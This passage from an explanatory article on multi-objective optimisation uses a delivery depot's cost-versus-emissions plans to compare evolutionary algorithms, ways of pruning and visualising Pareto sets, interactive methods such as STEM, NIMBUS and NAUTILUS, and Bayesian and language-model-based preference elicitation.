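| Fourth | 200 | 200 | 101 | 99 | 100 |

The balanced plan differs greatly from every other plan, by 100 on two objectives. But on each objective, two other plans score 99 and 101, so its crowding distance is only 8/101, or about 0.08, and the algorithm discards it first. A manager looking for a compromise would not see the plan she most needed. *Difficulties of the NSGA-II with the Many-Objective LeadingOnes Problem* (2024) proves a similar failure on another artificial problem with four or more objectives.

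Other algorithms do better. NSGA-III replaces crowding distance with reference points spread across the front, and Zheng and Doerr note that it does not have this difficulty. *The First Theoretical Approximation Guarantees for the Non-Dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm III* (Deng, Zheng and Doerr, 2025) proves that the longest empty stretch NSGA-III leaves on the OneMinMax front is at most about 2.2 times the gap under even spacing. Making the population larger than the number of reference points does not improve this bound. *Proven Approximation Guarantees in Multi-Objective Optimization* (Alghouass, Doerr and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simple form of SPEA2, which compares each plan's distances to all the others, reaches the most even spread possible. The best guarantee for a comparable variant of NSGA-II is worse by a factor of about two.

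All these guarantees concern a two-objective toy problem, and NSGA-II has a long record of successful applications, but someone with three or more objectives has little reason to prefer it to its successors. Where a solver can handle them, a few epsilon-constraint runs are a quick way to check whether any of these algorithms has missed Pareto-optimal solutions.

### How the set grows

Even with a perfect algorithm, the manager would have more to read as the number of objectives grows. The table shows the growth in the number of solver runs for a grid with ten values per limited objective, and in the average number of non-dominated points among 1,000 random points.

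| Objectives | Solver runs | Non-dominated points among 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 100 | 28.8 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 76.5 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 157.5 |

The last column follows from a short argument. Let M(n, d) be the average number of non-dominated points among n random points with d objectives, all to be minimised. With one objective only the lowest point survives, so M(n, 1) = 1. For d objectives, sort the points by the last objective, best first. Only the points ahead of the i-th point can dominate it, because it beats all the later ones on the last objective. The points ahead already beat it there, so it survives exactly when none of them is also better on all of the other d − 1 objectives. In other words, it has to be non-dominated among the first i points on d − 1 objectives. If the objectives are independent, the i-th point is equally likely to be any of those i, so its chance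 of surviving is M(i, d − 1)/i. Adding up these chances gives:

M(n, d) = M(1, d − 1)/1 + M(2, d − 1)/2 + … + M(n, d − 1)/n

This recursion follows from two facts in *Simple, efficient maxima-finding algorithms for multidimensional samples* (2009). For two objectives, it gives 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000 ≈ 7.5, and applying it again gives the other rows.

For large n, the number grows roughly like (ln n)ᵈ⁻¹/(d − 1)!, a formula that Ilienko and Jin (2026) quote from earlier work in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*. The formula is inaccurate at this scale, giving 95 instead of 157 for five objectives. Ilienko and Jin's own result is that dominance stops ruling anything out at about 2.885 ln n objectives, which is 20 for 1,000 points. One random point beats another on all 20 objectives with a chance of about one in a million, and there are 999,000 ordered pairs, so on average only about one point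 in the whole set is dominated.

The argument assumes random points, no ties and independent objectives, but real plans are not like this. If two objectives rise and fall together, as fuel use and carbon dioxide do, adding the second hardly enlarges the set. If they conflict, the set is larger than the table suggests, and in OneMinMax it contains every solution. The figures are best read as a reason not to add objectives casually. They do not show whether people choose worse from 157 plans than from seven, which is a psychological question.

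### Showing fewer plans

A representative sample also has to grow with the number of objectives. Jiang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Do We Really Need to Approach the Entire Pareto Front*, calculate that ten objectives need 220 points even if each objective has only three divisions. Evaluating a single vehicle design can take 20 hours, so evaluating 220 would take half a year. For designs this slow to evaluate, they propose to use all the available evaluations to find one good solution, the one closest to an ideal-like point, because the decision maker will use only one design.

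They are right that a few hundred evaluations may not get anywhere near a ten-objective front. But their method assumes no knowledge of the decision maker's preferences, so it has to use a measure of distance in place of those preferences, as the method of the global criterion does. A depot manager who wanted A might therefore never see it. Asking the decision maker a few questions seems a better use of a small budget, if the answers can guide the search towards solutions that person would prefer.

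*An Efficient Evolutionary Algorithm for Few-for-Many Optimization* (2026) instead looks for a few solutions that together serve a very large number of objectives, with five solutions covering 100 objectives in one illustration. This suits an organisation that can use several solutions at once, but a depot that must pick one plan gains less, because that plan may do badly on the objectives that the other four were meant to cover.

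More often, an analyst computes a large set and then prunes it. The analyst can cluster plans with similar objective values and show one from each group. This hides differences within the groups, since plans with almost the same scores can use quite different vans or close different wards. If the software shows the average of a group instead of one of its members, that average may not correspond to a real plan.

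*Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization* compares three formal rules for pruning:

- Uniformity makes the two most similar plans on the shortlist as different as possible.
- Coverage makes the largest distance from any omitted plan to its nearest plan on the shortlist as small as possible.
- Directed coverage, a new rule, counts only the objectives on which the omitted plan would have been better.

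Suppose the depot manager wants to see two of the four plans A, B, C and F, with each objective divided by its range. Uniformity gives A and C, which leaves out every compromise. Coverage gives F and C, which leaves out the cheapest plan. Directed coverage gives A and C, though only narrowly. Under uniformity or coverage, improving a shortlisted plan can remove it from the shortlist. Directed coverage avoids this but can still omit an outlier. For uniformity and coverage, finding the best shortlist is NP-hard with three or more objectives, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. All three rules also depend on how the analyst scales the objectives, which reintroduces the arbitrary divisors of goal programming at a stage where the manager may not think to ask about them.

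Some programs highlight a knee point, a plan where the front bends sharply, so that a small gain on either objective requires a large loss on the other. The depot's front has none, because B lies on the worse side of the straight line from A to C. If B emitted 10 tonnes instead of 16, each tonne cut would cost 400 euros between A and B and 1,500 euros between B and C, making B a clear knee.

With two objectives, a knee is often not a neutral recommendation. It is commonly defined as the plan farthest below the straight line between the two ends of the front. The same plan has the lowest weighted sum when each objective is divided by its range and given equal weight. Plan E, at 30,000 euros and 5 tonnes, could therefore move the knee just as it shifted the weights. Pointing out a knee is reasonable, but a manager with a strict budget or a strong view on emissions also needs to see the rest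 of the front.

### Putting the plans on a screen

Two objectives fit on an ordinary graph. For more than two, *Task-based visual analytics for interactive multiobjective optimization* (Hakanen, Miettinen and Matković, 2021) lists parallel coordinates, scatter plots, spider web charts, heatmaps and interactive decision maps, among others. It leaves out the decision variables, such as which van goes where, because the best way to draw them depends on the application, but it warns that they may contain very important information. For example, a manager who sees only costs and emissions could choose a plan that her drivers would refuse to carry out.

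Plotting the objectives two at a time can be misleading. In *Data-Driven Multi-Objective Optimization of Large-Diameter Si Floating-Zone Crystal Growth*, a 2025 study of growing silicon crystals, most solutions look dominated in the pairwise plots, although many are non-dominated when all the objectives are considered. The study therefore uses parallel coordinates, which give each objective a vertical axis and draw each solution as a line across all the axes. Many crossings between two neighbouring axes mean that those objectives conflict, and many parallel lines mean that they improve together.

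A parallel coordinates plot keeps every objective value but distorts comparisons between objectives. Five objectives form ten pairs, but only four pairs are adjacent at a time, so a conflict between distant axes is easy to miss until someone reorders them. Each axis is usually stretched to the full height of the plot, which can make a difference of ten euros look as large as one of ten tonnes. With several hundred plans, the lines merge into a block, and the person has to filter them before she can read anything.

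An interactive decision map looks like a contour map. If the share of late deliveries were a third objective for the depot, the axes would show cost and emissions, and each coloured curve would show the best combinations of the two with at most 2 per cent of deliveries late, at most 5 per cent late, and so on. Scroll bars set limits on further objectives, and the map can handle about eight objectives in all. The manager can see how the trade-off between cost and emissions changes as she relaxes the limit on late deliveries, which would be hard to see in a table of plans. But she sees only one pair of objectives traded off at a time, and the curves are approximations. One version joins computed points with flat faces, which is correct only for convex problems, such as linear ones in which plans can be mixed freely. For the depot, it would draw a line from A to C, as if every combination along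 it were available.

Slider navigation raises the same difficulty in a sharper form. The computer prepares a set of plans, the manager drags a slider to ask for lower emissions, and the other values move with it. Hakanen and colleagues describe this as creating an illusion of continuous movement. Between two prepared plans x and y, the software can show a mixture:

λx + (1 − λ)y, with λ between 0 and 1

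If the constraints and objectives are convex, the mixture is a feasible plan, and its true values are at least as good as the averages on the screen. But it may not be Pareto-optimal, because a better plan can lie between the prepared ones. Researchers have measured this kind of error in radiotherapy planning. If the decisions are all-or-nothing, the mixture may not be feasible, because it could call for buying 40 per cent of a van or opening half a ward.

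Halfway between A and C, the depot manager would see a cost of 15,000 euros and emissions of 13 tonnes, but no such plan exists unless she can run A on some days and C on others. The software can check this by running the optimiser again with her chosen values as limits. The cheapest plan that emits at most 13 tonnes is C, which costs 5,000 euros more than the screen showed. The plan with the lowest emissions that costs at most 15,000 euros is B, which emits three tonnes more than the screen showed. The software should show her both plans before she decides.

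## How do interactive methods question a person and use the answers?

With an interactive method, the depot manager's answers determine which plans the solver computes next. Miettinen and colleagues describe the loop that most of these methods share:

1. The analyst computes the ideal point, estimates the nadir point and shows both to the decision maker.
2. The solver finds a Pareto-optimal plan to start from.
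3. The decision maker says how she would like the plan to change.
4. The solver turns her answer into a scalarised problem and solves it, sometimes in several versions.
5. She picks the best plan so far, and either stops or goes back to step 3.

The process sometimes has two phases. In the learning phase, the decision maker finds out what is possible and compares it with what she thought she wanted. The depot manager might ask for 12,000 euros and 10 tonnes, discover that no plan achieves both, and realise that she minds the extra cost less than she expected. In the decision phase, she looks for the best plan in the region she has come to like. If she is disappointed by what she finds there, she can return to the learning phase.

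The methods differ mainly in the question they put to her in step 3.

### STEM: which objective may get worse?

The step method, or STEM, which Benayoun, de Montgolfier, Tergny and Laritchev published in 1971, is one of the oldest. It starts from a plan close to the ideal point:

minimise the largest of wᵢ(fᵢ(x) − zᵢ\*) over all i, subject to x ∈ S

The weights come from the ranges of the objectives, so the manager does not have to supply them. In one version, each weight is proportional to the objective's range divided by the larger of its ideal and nadir values. For the depot, the weights are 0.42 for cost and 0.58 for emissions. The scores are 4.2 for C, 5.8 for B, 7.0 for D and 8.2 for A, so she sees C first.

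The analyst then asks her which values are acceptable and how much worse each of those could become. Suppose she finds 20,000 euros too expensive but would accept emissions above 6 tonnes. The solver then minimises cost alone, subject to her new limit on emissions. With two objectives, this is an epsilon-constraint run in which she chooses the limit.

If she allows 10 tonnes, she gets C again, and she has to allow 16 to get B. The question is easy to understand, but she has to guess how large a concession will lead to a useful improvement, and she can't tell from the result at 10 tonnes what would happen at 16.

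It can be useful to ask whether a limit could be relaxed. *A generalization of the Zionts-Wallenius multiple criteria decision making algorithm* (Kaliszewski and Zionts, 2004) describes a water management study in which the analysts slightly relaxed a limit on water quality and found acceptable solutions at much lower cost.

### Zionts–Wallenius: which of these two is better?

Zionts and Wallenius (1976), in *An Interactive Programming Method for Solving the Multiple Criteria Problem*, assumed that the decision maker has a value function which she cannot write down but which guides her answers to simple questions. Their algorithm uses a weighted sum as a stand-in for that function and narrows down the weights. If she prefers plan x to plan y, the weights must satisfy:

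w₁f₁(x) + … + wₖfₖ(x) < w₁f₁(y) + … + wₖfₖ(y)

The algorithm suits linear problems, where the solver only has to visit the corners of the feasible set. For example, suppose the depot can mix its plans from day to day and B emits 10 tonnes instead of 16, so that B is a corner along with A and C. With a weight of 0.5 on each objective, A scores 15, B scores 12 and C scores 13, so B is the first trial plan because it has the lowest score.

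The analyst asks the manager to compare B with its neighbours. She prefers B to A, so the weight on cost must be below about 0.71. She also prefers C to B, which lowers the limit to 0.4. The solver picks a weight below 0.4, say 0.2, and finds C. C's only neighbour is B, which she has already rejected, so the search ends after two questions. Her answers imply that she would pay more than 1,500 euros for a tonne, although she never named a price.

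When two plans are too similar to compare, the analyst asks the decision maker whether she would like a change in the same proportions as the difference between them, such as 6,000 euros more for 4 tonnes less. Kaliszewski and Zionts report that these trade-off questions have mattered little in practice, because for an algorithm that visits only corners they differ from direct comparisons mainly in how the information is presented.

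Sometimes no set of weights fits the manager's answers, even when she makes no mistakes. At the real depot, where B emits 16 tonnes, a manager who cannot spend more than 15,000 euros but wants some improvement prefers B to both A and C. No set of weights can satisfy both preferences, because B is unsupported. *Interactive multicriteria linear programming*, which extends the method, attributes such conflicts to approximating a curved value function with a linear one. The analyst then has to drop some of the constraints that the answers place on the weights. Some later methods fit a statistical model to the answers instead of enforcing each one strictly.

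The analyst can also set limits on the objectives. Alves and Clímaco (2007), in *A review of interactive methods for multiobjective integer and mixed-integer programming*, explain that with suitable limits, a weighted sum can reach any unsupported solution. With a cost cap of 15,000 euros, C drops out, and any weight on cost below 0.5 gives B.

### The reference point method: what values would you like?

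Wierzbicki (1979), in *The Use of Reference Objectives in Multiobjective Optimization*, doubted that busy decision makers would sit through a long series of comparisons. He suspected they would "send the analyst back to where he belongs". He also doubted that people think in weights. When he went shopping, he had goals and improved on them if he could. He wrote that he knew he needed milk, sugar, bread and a shirt for his son, and might add a toy if he had money left.

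His method therefore asks for a reference point, q, which lists the value she would like for each objective. The analyst reports the closest the model can come and asks whether she accepts it or wants to change her goals. To find that plan, the solver minimises an achievement scalarising function:

minimise maxᵢ wᵢ(fᵢ(x) − qᵢ) + ρ Σᵢ wᵢ(fᵢ(x) − qᵢ) subject to x ∈ S, with wᵢ = 1/(zᵢⁿᵃᵈ − zᵢ\*)

The first term is the largest shortfall from the goals, with each shortfall expressed as a share of that objective's range. Other choices of wᵢ are possible. Suppose the manager asks for 13,000 euros and 15 tonnes. The ranges are 10 and 14, so the shortfalls are:

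| Plan | Cost | Emissions | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.30 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.70 | −0.64 | 0.70 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

B has the lowest score, so the method finds it, although no weighted sum can. On a graph of cost against emissions, points with the same largest shortfall form a right angle instead of the straight line that a weighted sum gives. The corner of that angle can reach B in the dent between A and C.

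The second term, which the table leaves out, breaks ties. The number ρ is positive but tiny. If another plan cost the same as B and emitted 15 tonnes, both would have a largest shortfall of 0.10, and the second term would make the solver choose the cleaner one.

This method counts negative shortfalls in a plan's favour, so it avoids goal programming's risk of returning a dominated plan when the goals are modest. If the manager asks for 18,000 euros and 19 tonnes, B scores −0.21 and D scores −0.07, so the solver returns B, which has the lower score. Wierzbicki showed that any reference point leads to a Pareto-optimal plan, whether or not the goals are attainable.

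She can also learn about the alternatives around the first answer. In one version of the method, the solver relaxes each goal in turn by the distance between what she asked for and what she got. If she asks for the ideal point, 10,000 euros and 6 tonnes, the first answer is B, about 10.8 units away. Relaxing the cost goal by that amount gives C, and relaxing the emissions goal gives A, so this one request shows her the whole Pareto set. If she makes a realistic request, such as 13,000 euros and 15 tonnes, the distance is only about 1.4, and both extra runs return B again.

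The ranges still influence the result. If the expensive plan E were on the list, the ranges would be 20 and 15, and a request for 10,000 euros and 6 tonnes would lead first to C instead of B. Wierzbicki accepted that someone has to choose scales, but thought this easier than choosing trade-offs. The a priori methods gave good reason to doubt this, but his argument is more convincing here because the manager sees the result and can ask again. If she asks for exactly 14,000 euros and 16 tonnes, B scores zero whatever the scales, and every other plan falls short on at least one objective.

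The decision maker's main difficulty is knowing what to ask for next. The method gives her complete freedom, but Miettinen and colleagues concede that it does not necessarily help her find more satisfactory solutions.

### NIMBUS: how should each objective change?

NIMBUS gives her more structure. Looking at the current plan, she puts each objective into one of five classes:

- It should improve as much as possible.
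- It should improve to a level she states.
- It is satisfactory as it is.
- It may get worse, up to a limit she states.
- It may change freely for now.

She must put at least one objective in the first two classes and at least one in the last two, so classifying them reminds her that improving one objective means accepting a worse value in another.

The solver can then produce up to four plans from the same answers. One comes from a problem that follows her classes closely. The other three come from formulas that convert the classes into a reference point. This point uses the ideal value for objectives she wants to improve as much as possible, the current value for those she is satisfied with, and the nadir value for those where she allows any value.

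The extra plans are useful because the same answer can have more than one reasonable interpretation. Suppose she is looking at C and says that cost should fall to 15,000 euros and emissions may change freely. The first formula considers only cost, so it goes past her target and returns A, at 10,000 euros and 20 tonnes. The achievement function, with 15,000 euros and 20 tonnes as the reference point, returns B. If she had seen only A, she might have concluded that a cheaper plan means giving up all the savings in emissions.

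She can also save plans and ask for others between any two of them. The point halfway between A and C is (15, 13). A slider misled her by displaying this point as a plan, although no plan has those values. NIMBUS uses it as a reference point instead, and the solver returns plan B.

### NAUTILUS: which way should things improve?

All the methods so far show the manager Pareto-optimal plans, so to improve one objective she must give up something she has just seen. *NAUTILUS method* (Miettinen, Eskelinen and colleagues, 2010) takes a different approach, assuming that past experience shapes people's hopes and that they react differently to gains and losses. Someone who sees C first may find it painful to give up 6 tonnes, though she might have been content with B if she had never seen C.

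NAUTILUS therefore starts from the nadir point, where everything is bad. The manager says how she would like to improve, for example by dividing 100 points among the objectives. The solver looks for a Pareto-optimal plan in that direction, using the achievement function with the current point as the reference point. It then moves only part of the way there:

zʰ = ((n − 1)/n) zʰ⁻¹ + (1/n) fʰ

Here zʰ⁻¹ is the current point, fʰ holds the objective values of the plan the solver found, and n is the number of steps left, including this one.

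Suppose she plans four steps and gives 50 points to each objective. Starting from (20, 20), plan B improves cost by 60 per cent of its range and emissions by 29 per cent. D improves both by less, and A and C each leave one objective unimproved, so the solver aims for B. The next point is:

¾ × (20, 20) + ¼ × (14, 16) = (18.5, 19)

Both cost and emissions have improved, so she has given nothing up. At least one real plan, here B, is better on both objectives than the point (18.5, 19), which is not a plan. If she continues in the same direction, she passes through (17, 18) and (15.5, 17) and reaches B at the fourth step.

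She has lost access to other plans. Miettinen and Ruiz (2016), in *NAUTILUS framework*, call this loss the price of each step, and NAUTILUS can display it as the range of values still reachable without making any objective worse. Before the first step, cost could fall to 10,000 euros and emissions to 6 tonnes. From (18.5, 19), the lowest reachable values are 14,000 euros and 16 tonnes. She can no longer reach A, which emits more than 19 tonnes, or C, which costs more than 18,500 euros, so she will end with B unless she steps back.

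The person therefore makes a trade-off at the first step but only feels it later. With only two objectives, any step from the nadir point that improves both, however short, rules out the cheapest plan, which has the nadir emissions, and the cleanest plan, which has the nadir cost. Miettinen and Ruiz also allow a starting point that is clearly worse than the nadir point. From (22, 22), the first of four steps towards B leads to (20, 20.5), from which A and C are still reachable.

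Whether this is an advantage depends on how closely she watches the ranges. If she watches them closely, she is giving up results she could still have reached rather than values she already has, which may well hurt less. But she can rule out her favourite plan without noticing if she watches only the improving numbers.

Miettinen and Ruiz describe several versions of NAUTILUS that share the same step formula. The original accepts either points or a ranking of the objectives by how urgently they need to improve. NAUTILUS 2 asks for ratios, such as two tonnes less for every thousand euros saved. *E-NAUTILUS* (Ruiz, Sindhya and colleagues, 2015) adapts the idea to complex problems, including ones where each evaluation takes a long time. The computer prepares a set of Pareto-optimal plans beforehand, and at each step the person chooses among several improved points instead of stating a direction.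 Miettinen and Ruiz also recommend the approach for groups, because negotiations may go better when everyone can gain at each step.

### When to stop, and whether she may change her mind

| Method | The search ends when | Revising earlier answers |
|---|---|---|
| STEM | she wants no objective improved, or finds none good enough to relax | she relaxes a different objective |
| Zionts–Wallenius | she prefers the trial plan to its neighbours | the analyst has to remove constraints on the weights |
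| Reference point | she accepts a plan | she gives a new reference point |
| NIMBUS | she wants nothing improved, or will let nothing get worse | she reclassifies, or returns to a saved plan |
| NAUTILUS | the planned steps run out | she steps back |

Of the five, only Zionts–Wallenius assumes a fixed value function. In the 1976 version, this function is linear or, more generally, concave, meaning that each further improvement is worth no more than the last. *An Interactive Multiple Objective Linear Programming Method* (Zionts and Wallenius, 1983) extended the approach to a wider class of functions. Assuming a fixed value function allowed Zionts and Wallenius to prove that the 1976 method converges. But Alves and Clímaco point out that methods of this kind generally need the person's answers to be consistent throughout.

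The other four methods do not require this. Kallio, Lewandowski and Orchard-Hays (1980), in *An Implementation of the Reference Point Approach for Multiobjective Optimization*, say that their approach does not necessarily seek the optimum of any utility function. It produces a series of efficient solutions that interest the decision maker. Miettinen and colleagues say the process has reached "psychological convergence" when the decision maker is convinced that she has found what she wants.

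The proof assumes that the person's preferences stay the same, so it is less of an advantage than it seems. If the manager changes her mind in the learning phase, an early answer can keep the algorithm away from the plan she now prefers. With a reference point method, she can give a new reference point. But her satisfaction is weak evidence that the plan is good, and she may also stop because she is tired.

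The difference affects how researchers can test the methods. A formula can stand in for a person who only has to say which of two plans is better. But researchers could not deduce which reference point the manager would type in, even if they knew her value function exactly. They therefore need human subjects, as in an experiment in which 164 people used three of these methods.

### Waiting, and the plans she never sees

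For a problem with k objectives, each round takes one solver run in STEM, up to four in NIMBUS, and k + 1 in the reference point method if the manager wants the surrounding plans as well. NAUTILUS also takes k + 1, one to find the direction and k to update the reachable ranges. With five objectives and one minute per run, twenty rounds of the reference point method with surrounding plans take 120 runs, or two hours. A full grid of ten limits on each of four objectives takes about a week, but the manager can leave it running, whereas she has to return to the interactive method every six minutes.

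Such a conversation is impractical if one run takes hours, so the usual remedy is to do the slow computation first. Pareto Navigator, for example, which assumes a convex problem, builds an approximation from a small set of Pareto-optimal solutions. The person can explore it without waiting, and the method runs the original model again only when she finds something she likes. *Navigation Methods in Multiobjective Optimization* (Nieminen, 2024) treats such real-time tools as a subclass of interactive methods and includes two members of the NAUTILUS family. These tools avoid the wait but introduce approximation error, and the person may not notice if the prepared set has a gap.

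Interactive methods also take up the decision maker's time. Miettinen (1998), in *Interactive Methods*, expects this class to give the most satisfactory results, but only if the decision maker has enough time and ability to cooperate. Wierzbicki asked whether a perfect compromise from an imperfect model was worth more than a senior decision maker's time. An afternoon of her attention seems justified for a plan that will stand for twenty years, but not for the daily routes of a delivery fleet.

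The more serious risk is that she never sees a good part of the Pareto front. If STEM shows her C and she finds it acceptable, she may stop without learning that B costs 6,000 euros less. Miettinen and Ruiz cite a 1997 experiment by Buchanan and Corner as evidence that the starting point matters. Some methods also permanently exclude regions. In the Chebyshev method, she repeatedly picks a favourite from a small sample, and the next sample comes from a narrower set of weights around it. If her first choice was careless, she cannot recover the weights the method has discarded. On a non-convex problem, a local solver may also return a plan that is Pareto-optimal only among similar plans.

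One safeguard is to restart from a different plan. Another is to show the manager A and C, the cheapest and cleanest plans, before asking the first question. At the depot this needs no extra computing, because the runs that give the ideal point have already produced both plans. Whether she finds B still depends on her answers.

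## Can an algorithm learn someone's preferences from a few comparisons?

After each comparison, Zionts and Wallenius's algorithm continues with a single set of weights that fits the answers so far. Many other sets usually fit just as well, and they may favour different plans. Later methods keep track of these other sets, and some use them to choose the next question.

### Keeping every value function that fits

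Robust ordinal regression keeps every value function that is consistent with the decision maker's answers. *Interactive Multiobjective Optimization Using a Set of Additive Value Functions* (Figueira, Greco and colleagues, 2008) describes a version in which the computer first prepares the Pareto set and the decision maker compares a few plans from it. One plan is necessarily at least as good as another if every remaining value function rates it at least as high, and possibly at least as good if at least one does. The decision maker sees both rankings, chooses new plans to compare, and can revise earlier answers.

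Suppose the depot manager's value function is a weighted sum in which cost has weight w. If she prefers A to C, then 20 − 10w must be below 6 + 14w, so w is above 0.583. For every such weight, A also scores better than B and D, so one answer is enough to identify A as her best option. The algorithm doesn't need to know how she ranks B and C, which depends on whether w is above 0.625.

This is fast only because the program assumes that a weighted sum describes her preferences. A manager with a firm limit of 15,000 euros who still wants lower emissions also prefers A to C, so the program would recommend A, although her favourite is B. If the analyst asked about B, she would choose it over both A and C. Those answers would require a weight both below 0.5 and above 0.625, which is impossible, so they would show that the model is wrong. But an efficient program would not ask about B, because the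 model already implies the answer.

Figueira and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing any additive value function whose scores never fall as an objective improves. This class includes the curved emissions score that made B the best plan under an a priori method. With these functions, either A or B could still be the best plan after the manager answers "A over C". The program therefore has to ask her to compare A and B, and her answer to this second question identifies B as the best. The manager can also say that one preference is stronger than another. For example, she can say that cutting emissions from 20 tonnes to 16 matters more to her than cutting them from 16 to 6, which no straight-line score can represent.

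If no value function fits the decision-maker's answers, the program shows her which ones conflict so that she can revise them. Revising them is right if she has said that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, since no value function allows a cycle. But if her honest answers about B don't fit a weighted sum, the analyst should change the model rather than ask her to give up a sound preference.

### Allowing for mistakes

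Robust ordinal regression takes every answer literally, so one careless click can eliminate the function that describes the manager best. Bayesian methods only make that function less probable. They usually assume that she judges each plan by its true value plus a random error from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If u is her value function and Φ the cumulative normal distribution, the probability that she says x is better than y is:

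P(x over y) = Φ((u(x) − u(y)) / (√2 σ))

The √2 appears because each of the two plans has its own error. The probability is one half when the plans are equally good and approaches 1 as the gap between them grows.

In the depot example, take each plan's value to be minus its weighted score, so the gap between A and C is 24w − 14. Suppose σ is 3 and w is 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, all equally likely at first. The probability that she answers "A over C" is then 0.15, 0.54 or 0.89 respectively. If she gives that answer, Bayes' rule divides each of these figures by their sum, so the three weights now have probabilities of about 0.10, 0.34 and 0.56. Robust ordinal regression would have ruled out 0.4, but here it remains possible, and its probability can rise again if later answers support it.

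Most of these methods model u with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that gives an expected value and an uncertainty for every combination of objective values. Under this model, similar plans are likely to have similar values, so the manager's opinion of B is good evidence about plan F, which costs 1,000 euros less and emits one tonne more, but weak evidence about C. Unlike a weighted sum, the function can curve, so B can have the highest value.

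A Gaussian process is flexible enough to allow a preference for higher emissions. Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, tried two remedies. They started from a straight-line guess with equal weights, and they added comparisons, hidden from the user, that ranked each plan above the nadir point and below the ideal point. Both helped in simulations, but keeping the straight-line guess did harm, so they removed it after five questions.

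### Choosing the next question

Asking "B or D?" is a waste of the manager's time, since B dominates D. One rule for avoiding such questions chooses the one with the highest expected information gain, meaning the one whose answer should reduce the uncertainty about her preferences most. Another rule looks for a plan that might beat the best one so far:

EI(x) = E[max(u(x) − u(best), 0)]

The program chooses which plan to ask about by its expected improvement, which is the average amount by which the plan would beat the best one so far, counting zero if it falls short. Suppose the best plan so far is worth 0.60. A plan with an expected value of 0.58 and a standard deviation of 0.02 has an expected improvement of only 0.002. An unfamiliar plan with an expected value of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.20 has an expected improvement of 0.057. The program therefore asks about the unfamiliar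 plan, even though it is probably worse than the current best.

Zintgraf and colleagues used expected improvement to pick each new plan, and compared several ways of asking a person about it. In the pairwise version, the person compares the new plan with the previous winner. In the ranking version, she adds it to a ranked list of all the plans so far. In the clustering version, she names a single best plan and sorts the others into groups.

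With simulated users and five objectives, ranking generally did best and pairwise questions did worst. The paper's claim that ranking outperforms pairwise comparison is based on these simulations. In an online study that collected 50 responses, people had one minute with each type of question (pairwise, ranking and clustering) to find a job offer for a person described to them. All three types led to similarly good jobs. Participants answered about 15 pairwise questions in the minute but only 8 to 10 of the others. The simulations compared the types by number of questions, so they didn't account for this difference in speed. Most people preferred ranking, and clustering was the least popular.

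Two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam then used the tool to choose among 75 non-dominated traffic-control settings with 11 objectives. Both preferred ranking to pairwise comparisons, and it took fewer questions: 8 instead of 22 for one expert, and 12 instead of 20 for the other. They arrived at the same setting when they used ranking, but at different settings when they used pairwise comparisons. Their agreement under ranking is encouraging, but it could be chance with only two people, and nobody could check whether the shared setting was best for either of them.

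### Moving limits instead of comparing plans

In *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds*, Chen, Truong and colleagues (2025) again tested pairwise and ranking questions on people, against their own method, Active-MoSH. For each objective, Active-MoSH asks the decision maker for a soft bound, the level she would like, and a hard bound, the limit she will not go beyond. An objective scores 0 at its hard bound and 1 at its soft bound. Beyond the soft bound the score rises at a quarter of the rate and eventually levels off.

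Suppose the depot manager would like a cost of 12,000 euros and emissions of 10 tonnes, and refuses anything above 18,000 euros or 19 tonnes. These limits exclude A and C. B scores 0.67 on cost and 0.33 on emissions, and D scores 0.33 and 0.11.

Each round has three steps:

1. The program shows a few Pareto-optimal plans, chosen so that at least one should suit her under any weights she might have.
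2. She moves one bound.
3. The program treats the new number as an imprecise reading of her true bound. It also ranks the plans on the screen by how close they are to the new bound, and updates the probabilities of the weights as if she had given that ranking herself.

The inferred ranking is questionable because a manager who lowers her cost limit to 15,000 euros may only want to exclude expensive plans. She may not prefer a plan at 14,900 euros to one at 12,000.

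A second component, C-MoSH, slightly relaxes one of her hard bounds and searches for a plan that improves another objective. If it raised the bound on the depot's cost from 18,000 to 20,000 euros, it would find C, which emits 10 tonnes less than B.

In the user study, 21 online workers chose AI-generated magazine covers, balancing realism against vivid colour to suit an editor's brief. By the second round, Active-MoSH with C-MoSH had produced better images than pairwise questions or full ranking, though both adjusted p-values were 0.05, at the threshold for significance. Its lead over partial ranking, in which people order only some of the images, was not significant. The quality measure was also a value function with soft and hard bounds, the form that Active-MoSH assumes.

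Chen and colleagues recorded how long each answer took, and asked participants to rate each method from 1 to 5:

| Type of answer | Mean seconds per answer | Rated effort | Rated expressiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | 2.8 | 2.75 | 3.20 |
| Full ranking | 11.5 | 2.25 | 2.58 |
| Partial ranking | 16.7 | 3.00 | 3.58 |
| Soft and hard bounds | 9.7 | 3.75 | 4.25 |

Time is a poor measure of effort. A full ranking took four times as long as a pairwise choice, yet people rated it as less demanding. Moving a bound was quicker than ranking but felt hardest, perhaps because it requires an exact number. People also reported more effort with methods they found more expressive.

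Participants also trusted the bounds most, rating them 4.50 compared with 3.50 to 4.00 for the others. The study's behavioural measure of confidence is less convincing. It divides the round in which the first good image appeared by the total number of rounds. Someone who sees a good image in round 1 and stops after round 2 scores 0.5, while someone who first sees one in round 8 and stops there scores 1. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that tiredness can also make people stop.

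A case study also tested the methods in brachytherapy, which treats cancer with radiation sources placed inside the body. One expert replanned three past cases under a 30-minute limit. On a scale where 1 matches the plans the clinic had approved, the average score was 1.11 with bounds and 0.80 to 0.82 with the other methods. The gap is large, but it comes from one person in a field where clinicians already think in terms of dose limits.

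### Describing preferences in words

A language model lets the manager say what she wants in her own words. The simplest design gives the language model every option and lets it run the conversation. *Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation* (2024) argues that this takes a lot of computation when there are many options, and that only instructions or further training can influence the model's questions. Its alternative, PEBOL, keeps the probabilities in a separate Bayesian model. That model picks one option, the language model phrases a question about it, and a further step checks what the answer implies about the written descriptions of the options.

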